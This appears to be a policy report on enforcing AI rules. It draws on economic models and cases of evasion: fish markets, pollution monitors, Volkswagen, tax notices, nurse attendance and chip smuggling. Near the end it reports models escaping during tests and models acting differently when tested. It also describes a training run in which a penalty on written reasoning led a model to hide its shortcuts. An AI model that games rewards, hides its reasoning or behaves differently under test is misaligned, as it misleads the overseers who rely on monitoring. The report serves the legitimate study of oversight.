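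Epoch AI warns that all such estimates rest on limited data. Much of the improvement may come from better training data, including data that stronger models generate. Some new methods also save more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so a small developer may not get the full benefit. This would slow the erosion of thresholds for small developers but not stop it.

Meanwhile, Epoch AI reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. A fixed compute threshold therefore covers a growing number of models, some of which may no longer be near the frontier, while models below it become more capable. A regulator would have to raise the threshold to keep covering only the frontier, but lower it to keep covering the same level of capability.

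*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that the European Commission can change the EU threshold without a full vote in Parliament. To choose the new number, experts would need recent evidence on what models of different sizes can do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker's criticism that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". If a regulator stops paying for tests because it has a threshold, it will eventually lack the evidence it needs to keep the threshold useful.

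*Dynamic Monitoring* (2026) presents an economic model in which the regulator always needs new information. The facts keep changing out of its sight, and the regulated side adjusts to how it expects the regulator to behave. This regulator has a reason to keep inspecting companies that comply, whereas the regulator in the inspection game does not.

Specific facts go out of date quickly, so an agency investing early should probably spend less on collecting reports and more on things that last, such as experienced staff, secure access to models and the legal power to ask new questions.

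### When it pays not to know

In the worked example, the regulator was free to ignore the test result, so testing could not leave it worse off, apart from the cost of the test. Testing can leave the regulator worse off when knowing the result creates a duty to act or makes someone liable.

Suppose a developer's model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model causes harm of 1,000, but the developer bears only 300 through lawsuits and lost customers. If the developer knows that the model is dangerous, the law forbids the release, and it loses 500 in sales to competitors. Its expected loss is therefore 30 without a test and 50 with a perfect one. The developer is better off not testing, although the test would prevent expected harm of 100.

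Laws can accidentally give developers a reason to avoid looking for problems. SB 53's deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer discovers it, so a developer that searches its records less thoroughly will have fewer incidents to report. The law also excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith, so a company that has never run a particular test may find it easier to defend a claim that it knows of no danger. Its ignorance would have to be reasonable, but a court may struggle to decide which tests a reasonable developer would have run on a new kind of model.

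A developer could delay triggering a capability-based rule by not measuring the capability. Compute thresholds are harder to avoid this way, because a developer knows its compute budget in advance.

Regulators can have similar reasons not to look for problems. After an accident, an agency that had a warning in its files has to explain why it did nothing, while one that never asked can say nobody told it. The risk of blame is greatest when an agency lacks the staff to investigate or the power to intervene. In the earlier example of the more sensitive tool, the agency could review only 49 of its 140 flags. The other 91 would stay on record as warnings it had ignored, even though most were false.

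Acting on a false warning can also embarrass an official. An official who halts a safe model has to deal with an angry company, whereas the harm from a danger that nobody looked for may never be discovered or may happen after the official has left. An agency might therefore decline a test that would be worth 66.5 to the public.

A legislature can make ignorance less attractive by requiring the test itself. In the developer's example, a penalty of more than 20 for failing to test would make testing the cheaper choice if the developer was sure to pay it. Checking whether a company ran a test is usually easier than judging how dangerous its model is, though a regulator would still have to make sure the test was serious. A legislature can also require the agency to inspect, so that officials don't have to decide whether to look.

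Harsh penalties for problems that companies report themselves can discourage companies from looking for them. Anthropic found its three escapes only by reviewing its past test runs. If a developer expects a large fine for every escape it finds and none for those it misses, it has good reason not to start such a review. Smaller penalties for escapes that a company finds and reports promptly would encourage these reviews, as would a legal duty to conduct them.

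## How can enforcement teach companies to avoid detection?

When a regulator decides how harshly to treat a self-reported escape, other developers learn what to expect if they report one. Every enforcement action gives companies some information like this. Some of it helps them comply, but some can help them break the rule at less risk.

### What an enforcement action discloses

| What companies can learn | How it can improve compliance | How it can help evasion |
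|---|---|---|
| The regulator watches a particular practice | They review that practice before anyone asks | They move the conduct to an area they think nobody watches |
| Where the evidence came from | They expect staff, customers or victims to report violations | They limit what that source can see |
| Which test the regulator used | They run the test themselves and fix what it finds | They prepare for the test and leave the problem in place |
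| Where the threshold lies | They know which duties apply to them | They stay just below it |
| What the regulator missed | Very little | They learn which violations went unnoticed |

Companies can learn as much from a regulator's decision not to act as from a fine. When California decided that the Hugging Face hack did not have to be reported, every developer under SB 53 learned that it probably would not have to report a similar break-in. Other developers could learn from the European Commission's copyright letters in August that they should publish a summary of their training data, but much less about whether a summary with little detail would be enough.

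The company under investigation usually learns more than its competitors about what the regulator can detect. If the regulator's case covers three incidents and the company knows of a fourth, only the company learns that the fourth went undetected. Professional advisers quickly spread some of the other lessons. For example, the lawyer Mätzler shared takeaways from the AI Office's first information requests.

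A company considering a violation has to estimate the chance of an inspection and the chance that an inspection would lead to a fine. Enforcement improves compliance when it raises either estimate. But an inspection that raises one of these estimates can also help companies evade the rules by showing them how to make a fine less likely when they are inspected.

### A model of learning from inspections

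*Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) puts both effects into one model. The economists designed it for market sellers in Chile, where the government bans the sale of a threatened fish for one month a year, but it fits any company that faces repeated inspections.

In each period the company compares three options. Its gain from the violation is b, the fine is F, and p is its own estimate of the chance of an inspection. Evasion costs c and gives the company a chance g of escaping the fine if an inspector comes.

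- Complying earns 0.
- Violating openly earns b − pF.
- Violating with evasion earns b − pF(1 − g) − c.

The company doesn't know the true inspection rate, so it starts with a guess and updates it after each period. In the simulations the first guess is 5%, and in one version the company gives that guess as much weight as if it had already seen two inspections in 40 periods. After the next period, its estimate rises to 3 in 41 (7.3%) if there was an inspection and falls to 2 in 41 (4.9%) if there wasn't.

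Each inspection also shows the company how the inspectors work. A fish seller might notice that they rarely open the coolers at the back of a stall. The escape chance g therefore rises with the number of past inspections, up to a ceiling below 100%. In the main simulations, the ceiling is 70%, and g rises from 8% at the fifth inspection to 69% at the eighth.

Suppose the gain is 1, the fine is 18 and evasion costs 0.1. A company that knows nothing about the inspectors violates openly if it thinks the chance of an inspection is below 1/18, or 5.6%. Once g reaches 70%, an inspection costs a company that evades only 5.4 on average, or 30% of the fine. Its gain after paying for evasion is 0.9, so the violation is profitable until the perceived inspection rate reaches 0.9/5.4, or 16.7%. To deter the company, the regulator must either convince it that inspections are three times as likely as before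 or triple the fine to 54.

The required rate rises faster as g approaches 100%. It is 10% when g is 50%, 50% when g is 90%, and 100% when g is 95%. At that point, even an inspection that was certain to happen would barely deter the company.

Fines for AI developers are smaller relative to the gains from breaking the rules. A 25% chance of paying the maximum fine was enough to deter the developer with €20 billion in turnover. If that developer could spend a tenth of its €150 million gain to escape the fine 70% of the time, the regulator would need a 75% chance of inspecting it to deter it, even if inspections otherwise always caught violations.

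### Why more inspections can backfire for a while

An extra inspection raises the company's estimate of p, which discourages violations, but it also raises g, which encourages them. The first effect is stronger early on because the company has learned too little for evasion to be worth its cost. In the example, evasion is profitable only when g is above 10%, which is the cost of evasion divided by the gain.

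The next table applies the numbers above to two companies. Both start with the 5% guess, but one has an inspection every four weeks and the other every seven.

| Inspections | First complies | Violates again, with evasion | Complies for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 4 weeks | Week 5 | Week 31 | Week 65 |
| Every 7 weeks | Week 8 | Week 50 | Never |

From week 31 to week 49, the company with more inspections breaks the rule while the other complies, because the first has its seventh inspection in week 28 and the second doesn't have its seventh until week 49. Eventually the first company has had enough inspections for its estimate of p to pass 16.7%, and it complies again. The second company's estimate can never rise above the true rate of one in seven, or 14.3%, so it continues to evade.

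Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's simulations follow the same pattern. A 50% chance of inspection in each period prevents more sales than a 30% chance at first, fewer between about the twelfth and twenty-fourth periods, and more again after that.

The companies in the table treat inspections as random. A real company that noticed the four-week interval could comply in the inspection week and violate the rule in the other three. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak model predictability with a seller who works in two markets. If inspectors always visit the same market, the seller stops selling the banned fish there and keeps selling it in the other. Spreading visits across both markets is usually better in the short run, but in the long run the better schedule depends on how many inspections the regulator can carry out.

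In the example, deterring violations in either market takes an inspection rate of 16.7%. A regulator whose rates for the two markets add up to 40% can deter violations in both by inspecting each at 20%. If its rates add up to only 25%, an even split of 12.5% each deters nobody, so it does better to concentrate on one market and give up on the other. In a month-long field trial with the Chilean sellers, unpredictable visits reduced illegal sales more than predictable ones, but the apparent advantage of less frequent visits could have been due to chance.

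### Changing the method, or not auditing at all

The regulator in this model always inspects the same way. *Deterring fraud by looking away* (Okat, 2016) argues that every audit method has weaknesses, and that people who face the same method many times learn to exploit them. An auditor therefore deters more fraud by choosing the method at random.

A variation on the worked example shows how much this could help. The regulator has two inspection methods, and the company already knows both. If the company prepares for one method, it has a 70% chance of escaping the fine when the regulator uses that method and no protection when the regulator uses the other. The company can also pay twice to prepare for both. The table gives the perceived inspection rate that would deter the company.

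| Cost of preparing for one method | Regulator always uses the same method | Regulator picks one of two at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16.7% | 14.8% |
| 0.4 | 11.1% | 5.6% |

When preparation is cheap, the company prepares for both methods and the regulator gains little from choosing between them at random. When it is expensive, neither kind of preparation is worth the cost, and the required rate falls back to the 5.6% that deterred a company with no experience. Random choice also slows learning, since a company that has to see a method seven times to evade it would need about fourteen inspections to learn both.

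Smith School of Business' *Changes in Audit Attitudes Keep Managers Honest* summarises a study of managers which suggests that changing the kind of evidence financial auditors collect deters more than collecting more of it. Similarly, Huntsman School of Business' *New Study Finds Audit “Signals” Can Deter Fraud Before It Happens* reports that managers saw fraud as less risky if auditors repeated last year's steps. Managers who faced auditors that thought strategically were less likely to commit fraud, but expected to work harder at hiding any fraud they did commit. A less predictable regulator may therefore face fewer violations but find the remaining ones harder to detect.

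Okat's more surprising result is that in the extreme case an auditor gains by refusing to audit, even when audits cost nothing. Unlike von Stengel's inspector, Okat's auditor can inspect as often as it likes. An audit may catch a violation today, but it also gives the company another chance to learn the auditor's method. In the earlier table, inspecting every seven weeks instead of every four delayed the return to violations by 19 weeks.

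However, refusing to audit works only if the company still thinks an audit is possible. If a regulator stopped inspecting altogether, companies would learn nothing about its methods, but they would lower their estimate of p until they could violate the rule openly. An agency would also find it hard to explain to a legislature why it turned down a free inspection.

### Announcing what the regulator will check

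Announcing what will be checked sometimes works better than being unpredictable. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) uses the policing of speeding drivers to work out when an examiner should announce what an exam will cover. The answer depends on how hard it is for students to learn and for the examiner to monitor them. When learning is hard, the examiner should announce the exact requirements, because the incentive to study is too weak if it is spread over the whole subject.

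The same reasoning applies to a regulator that can check two of a company's ten duties each year. Neglecting a duty saves the company 1. If the regulator keeps its choice secret, each duty has a 20% chance of being checked. With a fine of 18, the expected penalty for neglecting a duty is 3.6, so the company fulfils all ten. If the regulator announced which two it would check, the company would fulfil only those two. With a fine of 3, the expected penalty when the choice is secret is 0.6, less than the saving, so the company neglects all ten. Announcing the choice would then make it fulfil the two announced duties, since neglecting either would bring a certain fine of 3.

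In this example, secrecy is better when the fine is above 5, announcement is better when it is between 1 and 5, and neither works when it is below 1. Under SB 53, a single violation worth more than $1 million to the developer falls into the last range, because the developer would profit even if it knew California was going to check.

*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) extends this idea to policing in general. It defines a crackdown as a period of intense monitoring, announced in advance, of an arbitrary group that is no more likely to offend than any other. In the paper's opening example, police can check 50 of 100 citizens. Half the citizens would never commit a crime, and the other half would commit one unless they were certain to be caught. If the police check people at random, all 50 potential offenders commit crimes. If the police announce that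 they will check the 50 citizens with brown eyes and none of the 50 with blue eyes, only the blue-eyed potential offenders commit crimes. There are about 25 of these, because eye colour is unrelated to criminality.

Everyone in this example knows exactly how likely they are to be checked. Some criminologists explain crackdowns as a bluff, in which a temporary show of force makes offenders overestimate the risk afterwards, and they warn that the bluff would lose its effect if overused. That warning doesn't apply to the kind of crackdown Eeckhout and colleagues describe, because it works without anyone misjudging the risk.

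Crackdowns are useful when a small increase in inspections deters few companies but a larger one deters many, as in Jin and colleagues' redesign model, which has a threshold. If each extra inspection deters fewer companies than the one before, the regulator should inspect all companies at the same rate. Eeckhout and colleagues prove that a regulator generally needs no more than two groups of companies, inspected at different rates. They also prove that a regulator with a larger budget should add companies to the crackdown group without changing either group's inspection rate.

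They also compare their policy with Lazear's, in which some material is certain not to be tested. Leaving one group unchecked is usually a mistake. Suppose a 10% chance of inspection would deter 40 of 100 companies, and the other 60 would need a 90% chance. The regulator can't tell the two groups apart and can carry out 50 inspections.

| Policy | Companies that violate |
|---|---|
| Inspect every company with a 50% chance | 60 |
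| Inspect about 56 companies with a 90% chance and ignore the rest | About 44 |
| Inspect 50 companies with a 90% chance and the rest with a 10% chance | 30 |

### Announced speed checks in Belgium

Eeckhout and colleagues tested their theory on police data from the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders. Between 2000 and 2003 the police announced some of their speed checks in newspapers, on the radio and online, and ran others unannounced. Each announcement named a section of highway and a six-hour period, but the police hid the radar machine and did not reveal which direction it would cover.

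On one major highway, drivers had about a 24% chance of passing an active radar during announced periods and a 2% chance at other times. The announcements reduced the share of drivers who were speeding by 2% to 19%, depending on the road and the statistical method. Most drivers who would have sped without the announcements still did, even though they were more than ten times as likely to be monitored.

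Eeckhout and colleagues also used a change in the police budget to test another prediction. After a reorganisation, the number of tickets the police could issue on highways more than doubled, from about 34,000 in 2000 to 78,000 in 2002. The police made about five times as many announcements, but the chance of meeting a radar during each announced period stayed roughly the same. The crackdown group therefore grew while its inspection rate did not, as predicted. Eeckhout and colleagues estimated that another 10,000 tickets would deter about 4,000 speeders, and that the benefit in lives saved would be close to the cost.

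### Where the theories agree and differ

Okat's auditor tries to be unpredictable, while Lazear's examiner may publish the requirements. A regulator can do both by announcing the subject of an inspection and varying the method. The Belgian police told drivers which road to be careful on but not where the machine was. The AI Office could similarly announce that it will spend a year examining how developers contain their models during tests, without disclosing which records it will request or which tests it will run.

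Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's long-run result also supports crackdowns, since it favours concentrating on one of two markets when the regulator lacks the resources to deter violations in both. Lazear reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone learns to evade, as do Eeckhout and colleagues. All three studies suggest that a small agency shouldn't spread its inspections so thinly that companies can ignore them.

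Researchers disagree about the effect of extra inspections. In Eeckhout and colleagues' theory, anyone who commits a violation while being monitored pays the penalty, so more resources, used well, can only reduce violations. For Okat and for Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, each inspection may also show companies a weakness in enforcement, so an extra one can do harm. Which account fits a particular rule better depends largely on whether a company can learn to pass the inspection without complying.

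### How far this applies to AI developers

The danger that inspections will teach companies to evade detection is greatest in the short run. In the long run, the company in Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model knows the true inspection rate and has learned all it can about evasion, so more inspections deter it better. A regulator that expects to inspect the same companies in the same way for decades therefore has less reason to limit its inspections. But a regulator that inspected each frontier developer once a year would take seven years to reach the seventh inspection. By then, the regulator would probably have changed its methods and the developers their models, so some of what the companies had learned would be out of date.

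The model may also overstate how much companies learn. It assumes that a company learns as much from an inspection when it is complying as when it is violating the rule. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak acknowledge that a more sophisticated version would make learning depend on what the company did. In the four-week and seven-week example, both companies learn mostly while complying. A real company that complied would see how inspectors work but could not find out whether its plan for evasion would have fooled them.

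Inspectors also learn from repeated inspections. *The Effects of Auditor Tenure on Fraud and Its Detection* notes that most empirical studies find that audits are better when the auditor has worked with the client for longer. An inspector who returns to a developer every year gets to know its records and staff, and may notice changes that a newcomer would miss. This weakens the case for replacing inspectors often, though the same inspectors could still vary their methods.

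Some inspections remain effective even when companies know how they work. A driver who knows where the radar is can slow down for it and speed up afterwards, which is why the Belgian police hid the machine. If the police measured average speed over the whole section, the driver would have to obey the limit throughout. In the model, disclosing a method is harmless if the chance of escape it creates is smaller than the cost of evasion divided by the gain. A check on whether a developer has published a summary of its training data easily meets this condition, because a developer can pass only by publishing one.

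A fixed set of questions for testing a model is much easier to exploit, since a developer could improve the model's answers to those questions and nothing else. Such a test may lose accuracy even if the developer is honest, because a model that recognises the test might behave differently during it.

Large AI developers can probably learn faster than fish sellers. They have lawyers who study every case, and the EU's procedures give a company under investigation access to the Commission's file. If the company inspected every four weeks reached its maximum escape chance after the first inspection, it would keep violating the rule for more than a year instead of stopping at week 5, because it would need that long to see enough inspections to raise its estimate of p above 16.7%.

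There are also only about five frontier developers. If a regulator inspects them all, none can count on escaping inspection. But each can also learn a lot from the others, because their models and safety procedures are similar to its own.

With so few companies, a crackdown would more naturally target an activity than a group of developers. Eeckhout and colleagues assume that people can't easily move out of the targeted group. Belgian drivers who wanted to avoid an announced check had to take slow country roads or travel hours earlier or later. A developer may be able to avoid a crackdown much more easily. If a regulator announced a year of intensive checks on released models, Alder could keep its strongest model inside the company.

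## Where has enforcement been followed by evasion?

In a 2015 field trial of their learning model, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak observed that some Chilean fish sellers sold banned fish in the markets that inspectors didn't visit. Alder would be doing much the same if it kept its strongest model out of reach of an announced crackdown. The trial is unusually informative because the researchers could check for themselves what the sellers were doing, which most regulators cannot do. Other evidence on evasion comes from taxpayers, nurses, polluters and a carmaker. In AI, the clearest cases involve chip smugglers rather than the developers who train models.

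### Fish markets in Chile

Chile bans catching and selling Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduces. The national fisheries agency, Sernapesca, finds it hard to police the fishermen, who work at night from scattered coastal villages, so it concentrated on the outdoor markets where most hake reaches consumers. Sellers rotate between these markets in groups, on fixed days of the week. The trial covered 106 groups in 280 markets.

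The researchers randomly chose 83 of the groups for inspections and assigned 34 of them to two visits a week and 49 to one. In a separate draw, 39 of the 83 got a predictable schedule and 44 got one that changed from week to week. Sernapesca also ran an information campaign in randomly chosen neighbourhoods, using letters, 80,000 flyers and 3,000 posters to remind people of the ban. Both inspections and the campaign reached 42 groups, while 41 had only inspections, 14 had only the campaign, and 9 had neither.

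Inspectors who caught a seller with illegal hake could confiscate the fish and fine the seller $200, about two weeks' earnings. The inspectors did not know they were part of a study.

The researchers hired 29 mystery shoppers to find out what sellers did when no inspector was there. The shoppers, mostly women in their forties, looked like typical customers. They made about 900 visits during the ban and asked for hake even when none was on display. The shoppers did not know which markets Sernapesca was inspecting, and the researchers never told the agency which sellers had broken the law.

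Before the inspections started, about 43% of sellers in the comparison markets offered hake. Open sales in those markets fell by 21 percentage points during the month. Where sellers faced inspections but no campaign, open sales fell by a further 17.8 points. However, some sellers had only hidden the fish. When the researchers also counted hidden and supposedly frozen hake, the extra fall was 13 points, and the true figure could have been zero.

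| Compared with markets that had neither | Change in share of sellers offering any hake | 95% range | Cost per fish saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information campaign only | −13 points | −28 to +1 | $4.98 |
| Inspections only | −13 points | −30 to +4 | $6.05 |
| Inspections, predictable | −6 points | −22 to +10 | $13.11 |
| Inspections, unpredictable | −19 points | −38 to −1 | $4.51 |
| Inspections, twice a week | −7 points | −26 to +12 | $17.79 |
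| Inspections, once a week | −16 points | −34 to +1 | $4.13 |

The ranges are wide, and the costs per fish are just as uncertain because they use the same estimates. The best-supported difference is between predictable and unpredictable visits. If predictability made no difference, a gap that large would appear about 4% of the time. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also conclude that more frequent inspections backfired, but if frequency made no difference, a gap as large as the one they found between one and two visits a week would appear 28% of the time.

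The sellers had two main ways to avoid a fine. Some kept the hake in a cooler behind the stall. Others put it on ice and said it had been frozen since August, before the ban. Frozen hake was also illegal in September, but inspectors were much less likely to fine people for it. Many sellers admitted to the shoppers that the "frozen" hake was fresh, and stalls without a freezer were, if anything, more likely to offer "frozen" hake.

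These tactics spread over the month. By the end, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas were hiding or freezing it, and after a fourth inspection almost all of them were. The shoppers found no hiding or freezing in comparison markets more than 10 kilometres from an inspected one, or where sellers faced only the information campaign. In comparison markets closer to the inspections, about 4% of sellers hid or froze their hake, which suggests word had spread.

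This pattern fits the theory that sellers learned from inspections, but the researchers did not specify their tests of learning in advance. The evidence that sellers moved their sales to unvisited markets is also weakened because Sernapesca's staff chose which markets in a group to visit, partly for convenience. The visited markets may therefore have differed from the others in ways that affected sales.

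The inspections still seem to have done some good. Fishermen who supplied inspected markets were 24 percentage points more likely than others to report earning less than in the previous September. When hidden and frozen fish are counted, the inspections and the information campaign worked about equally well, and the campaign cost less per fish saved. An agency that counted only the fish on display would have concluded that inspections worked better. The government expanded the campaign the following year.

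An AI regulator that counts published safety frameworks and incident reports could make the same mistake, because it sees only what companies choose to show. It could send the equivalent of mystery shoppers to test a released chatbot, but not an in-house model. A data centre and its staff are much harder to hide than a fish. The closer parallel is the sellers who called their fish frozen, because a developer can easily describe a model's use in a way that puts it outside a rule, as Alder did when it argued that its engineers' trial was not "extensive" use.

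### Behaving well during the test

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses ground monitors to judge whether counties meet its limits on particle pollution. Many sites ran their monitors only one day in six because daily monitoring cost more. By a 1993 estimate, running a monitor every day cost about $41,000 a year, compared with $21,000 for one day in six. The EPA published the schedule, so polluters did not have to work it out from experience.

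*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) used satellite data to compare monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 sites where air monitors ran one day in six. Between 2001 and 2013, particle pollution was on average 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, a gap about as large as the difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap did not appear around monitors that ran every day, and it disappeared where a six-day monitor closed permanently.

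The average gap is small because most of the response came when a county was at risk of breaking the limit. The gap was more than 7% when the previous month's pollution had been above the annual standard, and close to zero when the air had recently been clean. Local governments, which face penalties when a county fails to meet the standard, may have helped to coordinate the response. They were about 10% more likely to issue a public pollution warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy, on days when the monitors were running.

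Zou found no significant gap at sites that took measurements every third day, which suggested that the EPA could solve much of the problem by doubling the frequency. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring*, published in September 2025, casts doubt on this. It found that fine-particle pollution rose by about 9% when every-third-day monitors were offline and by about 4% when daily monitors were offline. Daily monitors have no scheduled days off, so polluters could not have used the calendar to plan for those days. The Inspector General's office found no evidence of "malicious behavior" at any specific site, according to E&E News' *Watchdog warns industry could foil air pollution monitors*.

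In September 2015, the EPA accused Volkswagen of equipping about 482,000 diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and turned the emission controls fully on only during those tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy in 2014 by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. According to the EPA's notice of violation, Volkswagen first blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a repair that made little difference. It admitted what it had done only after regulators blocked sales of its 2016 diesel models by refusing to approve them.

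Volkswagen's case is the closest of these to AI model testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Volkswagen's cars contained software written to defeat the test, but an AI model might behave differently under test without anyone at the developer intending it. A regulator that found such a difference in behavior would still have to establish who, if anyone, was responsible.

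The air pollution results also suggest which developers a regulator should watch most closely. A developer whose models are far below its own risk thresholds has little to gain from timing its behaviour around an assessment, but one close to a threshold has much more to gain, especially if it knows or chooses the date.

### Correcting only what the authority can check

Ecuador's tax authority found that companies were reporting too little revenue, but it collected very little extra tax as a result. In 2011 and 2012, it compared companies' tax returns with records from their customers, banks and customs. It then sent almost 8,000 notices asking companies to correct returns that showed less revenue than these records did. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) examined how the companies responded.

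Most companies did nothing, and between 11% and 19% filed a new return, depending on the year. Some notices never arrived, but companies also had little legal reason to respond. The authority could prosecute a company for ignoring a notice only if it had delivered a written copy by hand, and it had used email to save money.

The companies that did raise their reported revenue also raised their reported costs, by an average of 96 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. Since companies pay tax on profit, the higher costs cancelled almost all of the correction. If the authority told such a company that it had found $100,000 in missing revenue, the company would on average add about $93,000 in revenue and $89,000 in costs, so its taxable profit would rise by less than $4,000. After Ecuador's compulsory payment of 15% of profits to employees, the 25% tax on that increase would bring in about $800.

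Companies most often adjusted "Other Administrative Costs", a category that is hard to verify. The authority had much better records of companies' sales than of their spending, so it could not tell false costs from real ones without a full audit.

Some of the added costs may have been real. Carrillo and colleagues suggest that companies sometimes leave out both sales and genuine costs to look smaller. But they doubt that careless bookkeeping explains most of the pattern. More than a quarter of the notified companies had originally reported no revenue, and companies raised their costs to match even when the missing revenue reached hundreds of thousands of dollars.

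Companies also responded differently when the notices stated how much revenue the authority had found. In the first round, the notices left this figure out. Companies that raised their reported revenue added only 36 cents for each missing dollar, and 6% of all those that filed a new return matched the authority's figure exactly. In the next two rounds, the notices included the figure. Companies then added 93 cents per missing dollar, and 36% matched it exactly. The authority did not choose at random which companies saw the figure, so other differences between the rounds could have contributed. Its records were also incomplete, so a company that matched them exactly could still have been hiding revenue.

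An AI regulator could face a similar response if it can check one fact much better than others. Records from a company that rents out chips might confirm a developer's training compute, but they would not show what the developer's tests found or how its staff use the model. The developer could correct its compute figure and still describe the risks in a way that left its duties unchanged. Similarly, if the European Commission told a company that it knew of three security incidents, the company might report exactly three.

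The low response rate is less likely to carry over to AI. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses to answer, and OpenAI and Anthropic replied to its questions. Frontier developers are also few enough for a regulator to pursue each one.

### When the enforcers weaken the rule

In the Indian state of Rajasthan, a monitoring scheme failed although it accurately recorded who was at work. Government nurses in Udaipur district were absent from their health centres so often that Seva Mandir, a local nonprofit, agreed to monitor attendance for the district. It installed tamper-resistant time clocks, and nurses had to stamp a register three times a day. A nurse absent for more than half of the monitored days in a month would lose pay, and one who did it again would face suspension.

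*Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) evaluated the scheme with unannounced visits. The table shows how often nurses in single-nurse centres were present on Mondays, their monitored day.

| Period | Monitored centres | Comparison centres |
|---|---|---|
| May to October 2006 | 59% | 30% |
| November 2006 to June 2007 | 43% | 43% |
| End of the study, July 2007 | About 25% | About 35% |

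The first comparison is less certain than it looks because random checks in the comparison centres began only in September 2006. In centres with two nurses, the effect lasted longer but had also almost disappeared by the end. Eighteen months after it began, the scheme no longer had any effect.

Recorded absences barely rose while this was happening. Instead, nurses had more "exempt days", when they were officially away on other duties, and more days when the clock did not work. Some of the broken clocks looked as though somebody had thrown them at a wall. A nurse with a broken clock did not have to stamp the register until she received a new clock, and it became harder and harder to find her to deliver it.

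Nurses could break clocks alone, but they needed their supervisors' cooperation to claim false exemptions. The number of official meetings had not increased, but nurses reported more fieldwork, such as surveys and immunisation, which was hard to check. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the local health administration had undermined its own scheme. It was under pressure from the nurses, and quietly accepting excuses was less embarrassing than cancelling a rule that asked them to come to work half the time. Patients did not object, since most had already turned to private healers and doctors.

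State and local agencies in the United States often run their own air monitors, and some may have switched them off when they expected high pollution. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, by Mu, Rubin and Zou, tested whether monitors tended to stop working when local governments were warning the public about pollution. A monitor in Jersey City, which people suspected had been shut down deliberately during a huge traffic jam in 2013, recorded 33% less often on days with a pollution alert. Among more than 1,300 monitors nationwide, the study found clusters with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas. The timing is suspicious, but it cannot show why any particular monitor stopped.

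The officials who received the nurses' attendance records did not want to act on them, so better detection would not have saved the scheme. AI rules also have exemptions, such as the AI Act's exemption for research and testing. A regulator under political or commercial pressure could interpret these more and more generously, though each decision might look reasonable on its own. The companies an AI agency regulates would have far more influence than the nurses did, although the agency would also be under more public scrutiny than a district health office.

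### Trackers in shipments of AI chips

Governments have more experience enforcing limits on AI chips than duties on AI developers. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. Smugglers have responded by buying chips through intermediaries and sending them on to Chinese customers.

In August 2025, Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of servers containing AI chips when they suspected the servers would be diverted to China. The trackers could help investigators build a case against the people involved, but some of those people already knew about the method. In a case against two Chinese nationals charged with illegally shipping tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips, an affidavit describes one participant telling another to look carefully for a tracker. Resellers of restricted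 chips also told Reuters that they regularly searched shipments for trackers.

This is direct evidence that people in the trade had learned about a detection method and were trying to defeat it. It doesn't show how often they succeeded, because a tracker that stays in place can lead to a court case, while one that a smuggler finds may leave no public record. The trackers could still deter some smuggling after the method became known, because searching every shipment takes time and a smuggler who finds nothing can't be sure there is no tracker.

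In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling in a case involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. In a related case, prosecutors alleged that workers at American warehouses had replaced the labels on chips with those of a fake company before export. Like the Chilean sellers with their "frozen" fish, they were relying on inspectors to treat one description of the goods more leniently than another.

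Frontier developers have much more to lose than smugglers. A smuggling business can close and reopen under another name, while a developer has well-known products, investors and thousands of staff who might report a violation. The smuggling cases matter more for regulators who use chip sales to identify who could be training a large model. Those regulators would miss anyone using diverted chips, including developers the rule was most meant to catch.

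### Developers and their models

It is much harder to tell whether developers themselves are evading AI rules. The AI Office sent its first formal requests only in August 2026, so developers have had little time to adapt to its methods. OpenAI's models escaped to RubyGems before the office had enforcement powers, so the company's initial failure to report it cannot have been a reaction to enforcement by the office.

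*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to require a regulator's approval for frontier models, lists unauthorised deployment, for example inside a company, among the main challenges for such a system. This is a prediction about a future system, not an observed case.

Economists sometimes detect evasion by looking for an unusual number of reports at a particular value. In Ecuador, fewer than 4% of ordinary tax returns reported exactly the revenue the tax authority had on record, compared with 36% of corrected returns filed after companies had seen that figure. An unusual number of models trained with just under 10^26 operations could similarly suggest that developers were avoiding California's threshold. But the handful of developers who train large models produce too few for such a pattern to be convincing, and outsiders often have to estimate the compute. A developer might also stay below the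 threshold because it had found a way to train with less compute. A change in a model's name or stated purpose is just as ambiguous without internal records of the developer's reasons.

The evidence is better on how AI models respond to penalties, which is a useful analogy even though models are not companies. In October 2026, Google described a training accident in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Developers can reward or penalise a model's behaviour during training. In this run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering.

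Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who monitored only the written reasoning would therefore have overestimated the improvement.

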